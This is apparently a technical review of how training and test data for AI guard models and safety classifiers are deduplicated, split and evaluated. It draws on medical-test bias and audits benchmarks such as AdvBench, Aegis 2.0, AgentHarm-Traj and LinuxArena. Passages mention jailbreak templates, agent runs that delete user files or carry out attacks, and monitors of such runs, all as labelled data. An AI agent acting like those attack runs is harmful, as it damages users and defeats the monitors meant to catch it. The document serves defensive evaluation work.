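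Even identical prompts can have different labels. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, audited the published files of Aegis 2.0 and found 165 training prompts labeled both safe and unsafe. Annotators voted on whole conversations, so the response could have changed a prompt's label. If a program kept only the first copy of each prompt, the label it kept would depend on the order of the file.

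### How repetitive the collections are

AdvBench, the set of direct harmful requests that Fomin and Wang and colleagues used, contains 520 prompts. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a competing benchmark, counted only 58 distinct behaviours among them, an average of about nine prompts each. The researchers compared the prompts both manually and automatically, so the count depends partly on what they regarded as the same behaviour.

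*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity of every pair of prompts in AdvBench. The share of prompts with a near-copy was about 89% at a similarity threshold of 0.85, over 45% at 0.95, and just over 11% at 0.99. Because the result depends so heavily on the threshold, a comparison with other data is more informative. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

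Datasets other than AdvBench are also repetitive. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that most harmful items in BeaverTails reworded the same actions. Records of ordinary use can be repetitive too. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports that deduplication with MinHash reduced WildChat, the public collection of chatbot logs, from about 990,000 conversations to about 520,000. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports that a small number of WildChat's users contributed many similar prompts. Without deduplication, a sample of harmless prompts from WildChat would over-represent those users' habits.

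Fomin audited the 18 pooled data sets behind the malicious-prompt probes and found 10.5% exact duplicates across data sets. All were harmless prompts shared by the harmless-only collections, such as stock instructions and email headers.

Fomin writes that holding out a whole data set eliminates the leakage from these duplicates. That seems wrong, because when one harmless collection is held out, copies of its prompts remain in the other harmless collections used for training. It is still plausible, as the audit concludes, that removing the duplicates would if anything widen the gap between the two tests. Cross-validation scores were close to perfect anyway, and the probes would probably have flagged more of the held-out harmless prompts if they had not trained on copies of them.

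A search for exact copies can also miss overlap between sets of malicious prompts. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) checked 250 AdvBench requests against HarmBench and found no copies, though some requests had related intentions. Training Fomin's probes on one of the two sets still helped them with the other.

Repetition within Aegis 2.0 affected both its class ratio and its test set. Alderete and colleagues found that its 29,095 usable training rows contain only 23,076 different prompts. One of its two training files has 5,000 rows that pair unsafe prompts from the other file with generated refusals. The refusals are useful for training a response classifier, but a prompt classifier only receives more copies of unsafe prompts. These copies raise the unsafe share from 50.7% to 59.1%, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. Alderete and colleagues' classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts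 that look harmful. They suggest that the copies may have contributed to these false alarms, but they did not retrain without the copies to check.

In the test set, 219 of 1,964 rows repeat a training prompt, and 34 of those have the opposite label from the training copy. A classifier that memorised its training data would get the 34 wrong and the other 185 right. Alderete and colleagues removed all 219 before testing.

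### Rules in three guard data sets

When Rao and colleagues generated harmful prompts for WildGuardMix, they removed near-duplicates with MinHash, using three-item sequences and a threshold of 0.5. If the items are words, the bomb and bread prompts score exactly 0.5. But they would not have removed a prompt for resembling its matched counterpart if they compared harmful prompts only with one another, as the description suggests.

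*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent guard whose decisions depend on who the user is. A program deletes an example only if its query and user profile both resemble those of an earlier example, with similarity above 0.80 for the query and 0.92 for the profile, measured on three-character sequences. If two users with different enough profiles ask the same question, both examples stay in the data. But if the same user asks two long queries that differ in one important word, the program can delete the second.

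*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, uses the term "deduplication" for a quite different step. The paper notes that generated safety data often phrase safe requests as questions and harmful ones as commands. A program measures how strongly each word is associated with each label and predicts every example's label from its words alone. It deletes the 0.2% of examples that it predicts correctly with the most confidence, then repeats the process on the rest. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language.

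Such a program would tend to delete a harmful prompt about a bomb and keep a harmless one about a bath bomb, because the word "bomb" correctly predicts only the first label. It therefore preserves hard negatives that a similarity threshold might delete. But it could remove too much, since "bomb" is evidence of harm, and a classifier trained on the remaining data may give the word too little weight.

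No published experiment appears to have varied the threshold for near-duplicates and measured the effect on a safety classifier. The closest is *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for the actions of AI agents. *StepGuard* retrained the model once without the training records whose tools were more than 0.90 similar to tools in the test benchmarks, and found no systematic loss of performance. That is evidence against leakage through the tools, but testing a single threshold can't show where it should be set.

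Experiments on other models disagree, or test something different:

- *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) removed generated images that were too similar to real training images. The classifier's score stayed about the same at thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99.
- *CE-Dedup* (2021) retrained image classifiers after removing duplicates at several thresholds and recommended a narrow middle range.
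- *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that the developers of FineWeb-Edu, a text collection for training language models, got worse models after removing near-duplicates across the whole collection.
- *Primus* (2025) found the opposite with cybersecurity text. Its developers reduced 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion by deduplication, and the result trained a better model than 0.23 billion tokens chosen at random.

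*Primus* includes a random sample of the same size as a control, which OpenAI's test of image deduplication lacked. But a language model learns to continue text with or without labels, and none of these experiments covers the main danger for a safety classifier, which is that two similar texts can have opposite labels.

### Four treatments of a cluster

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. One jailbreak template appears in 600 of the harmful prompts and in 50 of the harmless ones, where users put an innocent request into it. A program groups these 650 prompts into one cluster, and every other prompt is unique. The developer can keep one prompt per cluster, or keep every prompt and weight it by one over the size of its cluster. They can also keep every prompt unweighted but never split a cluster between the training and test data, or they can deduplicate each class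 separately. The last row of the table shows the result of deduplicating only the harmful class.

| Treatment | Harmful total | Harmless total | Template prompts, harmful to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, never split a cluster | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 to 50 |
| Weight by one over cluster size | 400.9 | 950.1 | 0.92 to 0.08 |
| Keep one per cluster | 401 | 950 | Usually 1 to 0 |
| Deduplicate within each class | 401 | 951 | 1 to 1 |
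| Deduplicate the harmful class only | 401 | 1,000 | 1 to 50 |

Deduplicating only the harmful class lowers its share of the data from 50% to 29%. In the original data, a prompt that uses the template is 12 times as likely to be harmful as harmless, but after deduplication it is 50 times as likely to be harmless. Giving the classes equal total weight would correct the overall ratio but leave the template's odds of being harmful at about 2.5 to 50. Unless the developer recorded the size of the cluster, the remaining data no longer show that the template was the most common attack.

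Keeping one prompt per cluster usually deletes all 50 harmless uses of the template. It also reduces variety within the harmful class. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises a pruned version of AdvBench for having almost a single query per topic. *HarmBench* notes that different phrasings of one request can be highly informative, although it does not include them in its own count. These phrasings matter especially for training, because attackers can reword their requests.

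Deduplicating within each class is safer than keeping one prompt per cluster because it keeps at least one harmless use of the template. But it makes the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts 1 to 1 in every mixed cluster, whatever the ratio was before.

Weighting keeps all the wordings and the 12-to-1 ratio within the cluster, but the whole cluster counts only as much as one unique prompt. That is too little if the 600 prompts came from 600 different attackers. The closest evidence on weighting comes from Fomin, who weighted each prompt by one over the size of its data set. Accuracy on held-out data sets fell by 1.0 point, and by 0.5 points with a milder version. Weighting by cluster might work better, because a cluster of near-duplicates is a much narrower group than a data set.

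Keeping each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split removes the leakage and leaves the training proportions unchanged. HaloGuard's developers split their matched pairs this way. However, this method makes the test result less certain. If the template falls on the test side, 650 of the test prompts are variations on one case, and a classifier that happens to recognise that case will score well. The developer can give those prompts less weight in the test score without changing the training data.

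Whether to keep the original proportions of near-duplicates depends on where the copies came from. If 600 users sent the same attack template, the count is evidence about the attacks in use. If a language model generated the 600 versions, or the developers repeated the template to attach refusals to it, the count reflects how they built the data set, and giving the copies a lower weight does no harm.

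A developer can also use different thresholds for different purposes. *DecomposeRL* uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.70 to remove training claims that resemble each other, but a threshold of 0.90 to remove those that resemble test claims. A stricter check for overlap with the test set would use 0.70 there too, because training on a paraphrase of a test prompt can raise the test score.

Rules made for long documents may also fail on prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing a training document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in any test example. A prompt such as "How to make a bomb" is shorter than 13 tokens, so this check could not match it. The median prompt in Aegis 2.0 has 16 tokens, and therefore only four such sequences.

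### Transcripts that share most of their text

A transcript of an AI agent's work usually includes a system prompt, tool descriptions and tool output, much of which is the same for every run in the same environment. Suppose two transcripts share 900 word sequences from the system prompt and tools, and each also has 100 unique ones from the agent's own actions. Their Jaccard similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82, even if one agent did its job and the other deleted the user's files. *StepGuard* reports the same effect with embeddings, where including the tool descriptions made training and test records look more alike.

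The developer can remove the shared text before comparing examples. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined a public sample from LinuxArena, a set of agent runs in live software environments. The sample repeats runs with different monitors' responses, under identifiers that are supposed to be unique. They removed only the monitor's response and hashed all the actions, which reduced 918 records with shell commands to 576.

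Deduplication can also remove too much. In another data set, AgentHarm-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which the agent called the same tool with the same arguments, but some steps were labeled "safe" and others "unsafe". The steps differed in context, such as the user's request. A guard model gave the unsafe steps an average score of 0.92 and the safe ones 0.41, so it must have used that context. Deduplicating by action alone would have merged these steps and deleted the examples that require a classifier to read the rest of the record.

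Transcripts can also leak information when no two are near-duplicates, because runs on the same task use the same tools and files. Demirkiran and Ernstberger showed this with AgentDojo-Traj, which has 1,220 agent steps from four domains. They built a lookup table that uses only the tool's name and predicts that tool's most common label in the training data. When they kept each interaction on one side of the split but included all domains on both sides, the table had an F1 of 0.901. When they held out a whole domain, its F1 fell to 0.495. Keeping each interaction's steps together therefore did not prevent a rule based only on tool names from scoring well.

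Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain, so the table's predictions on the held-out domain were usually guesses. A real guard model reads the tool's description, so its score may drop much less. The result shows how much of the score on the easier test a guard could get by memorising tools, but it doesn't show how much of any actual guard's score comes from doing so.

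Records should also be grouped by the model that produced them. Models differ in traits such as command length, so if one model produced most of the attacks, a classifier can learn to recognise that model. Demirkiran and Ernstberger checked for this in LinuxArena, where shorter commands predicted attacks with an AUC of 0.910. Using only records from the Claude Haiku model, they still got 0.943, so mixing models didn't cause that shortcut.

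Holding out both a task and a model leaves a lot of data unused. Ten tasks and four models make 40 combinations. If the developer tests on one task with one model, the training data can include only the 27 combinations with neither that task nor that model, and the other 12 go unused. Holding out tasks and models in separate tests wastes less data, but neither test measures performance when both are new.

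The number of steps per interaction also affects the test score. In AgentHarm-Traj, the 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and the 125 harmless ones average 1.65, so 72% of the steps are unsafe but only 37% of the interactions are harmful. The guard model's F1 was 0.902 when every step counted equally, but flagging every step as unsafe would have scored 0.836. When every interaction counted equally, the guard's F1 fell to 0.719, while its balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the class ratio, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776. The guard was therefore no worse at telling the classes apart, and most of its high F1 came from the long harmful interactions.

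## Medical tests evaluated on healthy controls

A guard model's score can depend heavily on the mix of cases in the test set, as it did with the agent records in AgentHarm-Traj. Medical tests have the same problem, and researchers have estimated its size by comparing hundreds of published studies.

Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. They thought better study design might have prevented the early optimism about carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer that later disappointed doctors. Other researchers later called this problem spectrum bias.

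Selection bias takes an extreme form in studies that compare severe cases with healthy volunteers. Severe disease is easier to detect, so the test catches a larger share of sick people than it would in ordinary practice. It also raises fewer false alarms, because healthy volunteers don't have other illnesses that can produce the same result. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure. Its level can also rise in kidney failure and pulmonary hypertension. Patients who have those conditions but not heart failure are hard negatives, and a doctor may well order the test for them.

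Usher-Smith and colleagues also give an invented example in which researchers test 40 patients with bacterial infections from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. The test catches 97% of infections with a false-positive rate of 3%. In the general population, it catches 72% with a false-positive rate of 8%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first pair of figures means that 78% of positive results are correct, and the second means that 50% are. Both calculations use the right base rate, so correcting for the base rate does not remove spectrum bias.

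### How much the study design matters

Researchers often measure the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. For a test that catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy, it is (80/20)/(20/80), or 16. The relative diagnostic odds ratio divides the ratio from studies with a particular design flaw by the ratio from studies of the same test without it. A value above 1 means the flawed studies make the test look more accurate.

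Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined 184 studies. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 487 studies, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. The table gives the relative diagnostic odds ratios from both papers, with 95% confidence intervals.

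| Design | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people and controls recruited separately | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) for severe cases and healthy controls, 1.1 (0.4–3.4) for other such designs |
| Different definitive tests for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| No definitive test for some patients | No consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | Not reported | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |

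If both error rates fell equally, a ratio of 3 would make the test in the example above appear to catch 87% of the sick and flag 13% of the healthy. That is a large error for a buyer comparing two tests, but the ratio in Usher-Smith and colleagues' invented example is much larger, at about 35.

The 4.9 is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from five studies of two tests and its interval includes 1. The design greatly exaggerated the accuracy of a test for one type of bacterial infection but had much less effect on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Lijmer and colleagues' interval is narrower partly because their method assumes that a flaw has the same effect on every test, which Rutjes and colleagues consider less appropriate. The direction of the bias is therefore more certain than its size.

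A comparison for a single test gives a smaller difference. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.90 for a blood marker of sepsis in six trials whose controls included healthy people, and 0.85 in four trials whose controls all had inflammation without infection. The review calls these results similar and did not test the difference, but they mean that when a patient with sepsis was paired with a control, the marker ranked the two wrongly in 10% of pairs in the first group of trials and 15% in the second.

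The choice of sick people may matter even more than the choice of controls. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found that study design generally affected the share of sick people caught more than the share of healthy people cleared. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a meta-analysis of scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without. A developer of a safety classifier should therefore also check whether the harmful test examples are all blatant.

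The last row of the table shows a bias in the other direction. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that doctors often don't refer patients who are very likely or very unlikely to have the disease, so the uncertain cases remain. A benchmark made only of hard negatives can lower a guard model's score in the same way.

### X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and children without it

Developers trying to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays in 2020 had few images of the disease and took their negative examples from whatever collections were available. Roberts and colleagues reviewed the resulting models in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021). Their search returned 2,212 studies, and 62 passed screening for detailed review. They judged none of the models suitable for clinical use.

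One popular set of negatives consisted of X-rays of children aged one to five, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults. A classifier could separate the two groups by recognising a child's chest. Developers also combined public collections that shared some images, which can put the same image in both the training and test data.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined classifiers trained on positive X-rays from some places and negative X-rays from others. The classifiers did very well on new images from those places and much worse on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on clues to an image's source, such as text markers on the X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders.

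DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a classifier at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work there. For example, if both hospitals use portable machines mainly for their sickest patients, a classifier that recognises portable X-rays will do well at both. Developers can reduce this risk by taking positives and negatives from the same queue of patients, but that takes longer. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of imaging AI still typically begin with separately collected cases and controls because this is more convenient.

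### Checking only what the filter flagged

Verification bias arises when a test's result influences which patients get the definitive test. Begg and Greenes published an early correction for it in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer. Doctors can take a tissue sample from a spot the scan highlights, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to take one.

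Moderation logs have the same fault if reviewers read only the conversations a filter has flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the filter flags 400 conversations, 80 of them harmful. Reviewers know only about those 80 harmful conversations, so they measure the filter's detection rate as 100% when it is actually 80%. The 20 harmful conversations the filter missed are labeled as negatives in the training data.

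Those 20 are 0.2% of the 9,600 unflagged conversations but a fifth of all the harmful ones. A new classifier trained on these labels would probably miss similar cases, just as the detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained on incomplete labels did.

The labels would also make a better filter look worse. Suppose a replacement flags 75 of the 80 known harmful conversations and 15 of the 20 unknown ones. It catches 90% of the harm, ten points more than the old filter. Measured against the labels, it catches 94%, six points less than the old filter, and its 15 new detections count as false alarms.

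### Reading a random sample of the rest

The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations as well. If reviewers read 960 of the 9,600, they should find about two harmful ones. Each conversation in the sample represents ten, so reviewers would estimate 20 missed conversations and a detection rate of 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.

Begg and Greenes' correction is the same calculation applied to patients. It assumes that, among patients with the same result on the test being evaluated, selection for the definitive test is random. This is true if the patients are a random sample, but may not be if doctors choose them for reasons missing from the data.

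Without the weighting, the reviewed conversations would give a detection rate of 80/82, or 98%, and a false-positive rate of 320/1,278, or 25%. The true false-positive rate is 3.2%. The two errors cancel in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is about 120 with or without the weights. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that this cancellation may explain why they found no clear effect when some patients had no definitive test.

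A sample of 960 gives only a rough estimate. There is a 12% chance that it contains none of the 20 missed conversations, which would make the filter look perfect, and a 13% chance that it contains four or more, which would put the estimated detection rate at 67% or lower. Reviewers would have to read 4,800 conversations to find ten missed ones on average. If only one unflagged conversation in 10,000 were harmful, they would have to read 100,000, which would take about 1,700 hours at one minute each.

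Reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, if they then weight each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. They still need to read some of the lowest-scoring conversations, because the filter may have given very low scores to a kind of harm it doesn't recognise.

A team might instead have people read the flagged conversations and a language model check the rest. De Groot and colleagues show the danger of this with a study of whether doctors can rule out a broken elbow by asking patients to straighten the arm. Patients who failed this test got an X-ray, while most of those who passed got a telephone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients who passed also had an X-ray. Correcting the results with their X-rays lowered the estimated share of passing patients who had no broken elbow to below the 97% the doctors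 wanted. The correction assumes that those 181 were typical of the patients who passed. A moderation team could avoid that assumption by having people read a random sample of the conversations the language model checked.

### Guard models tested on birthday parties

The controls for a medical test should be people without the disease for whom a doctor would order the test. Similarly, the controls for a guard model should be the harmless prompts it will classify in use. If the model screens all traffic, these are mostly ordinary prompts. If it classifies only prompts flagged by a probe that uses less compute, they are the probe's false alarms.

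*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Its four examples of harmless prompts are about organising a birthday party for a ten-year-old, the basics of machine learning, healthy meals and a slow internet connection. A guard model could pass all four without being able to tell a sensitive question from a harmful one.

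Most of the other harmless prompts are probably just as easy. Young lists 500 from the OpenAssistant conversations, 100 from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of jailbreaks, and ten written for the study. These add up to 610, but the paper gives a total of 510, so Young apparently left out the 100 from JailbreakBench, which were the most likely to be hard negatives. If so, 98% of the 510 come from OpenAssistant. The paper does not print those prompts, but Young sampled them from a general collection and did not select them for their resemblance to attacks.

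The false-positive rates therefore roughly measure how often a guard model blocks general conversation. For the three most accurate models they range from 8% to 12%, which is high for such easy prompts. They don't measure how often the models would block a nurse asking about overdoses. That rate is probably higher, as the false-positive rate of Kramár and colleagues' probe was on hard negatives.

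Even the rates for general conversation are uncertain. Young describes expert labelling only for the 145 new prompts, so some of the flagged OpenAssistant prompts may be harmful. The paper also gives two false-positive rates for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, 34% and 25.7%.

Young wrote ten prompts on the boundary between harmful and harmless but counted them as harmful. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The guard models let through 88% of these prompts, and Young counted each one let through as a missed attack. Letting through the question about chemicals would be correct under a policy that permits safety advice.

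The easy negatives also affect the paper's main finding, that guard models do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard 3 (8B)'s fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. However, the public group includes the 500 harmless OpenAssistant prompts, while 93% of the new prompts count as harmful. The paper's figures imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 22% of the public attacks and at least 19% of the new ones, so nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard did get much worse at catching attacks, falling from about 90% of the public ones to at most 36% of the new ones.

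Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smallest Llama Guard 3 may be better choices against new attacks, because their accuracy fell the least. Those two models also flagged the highest shares of harmless prompts, 34% and 36%. A guard model that flagged everything would have scored 93% on the new prompts.
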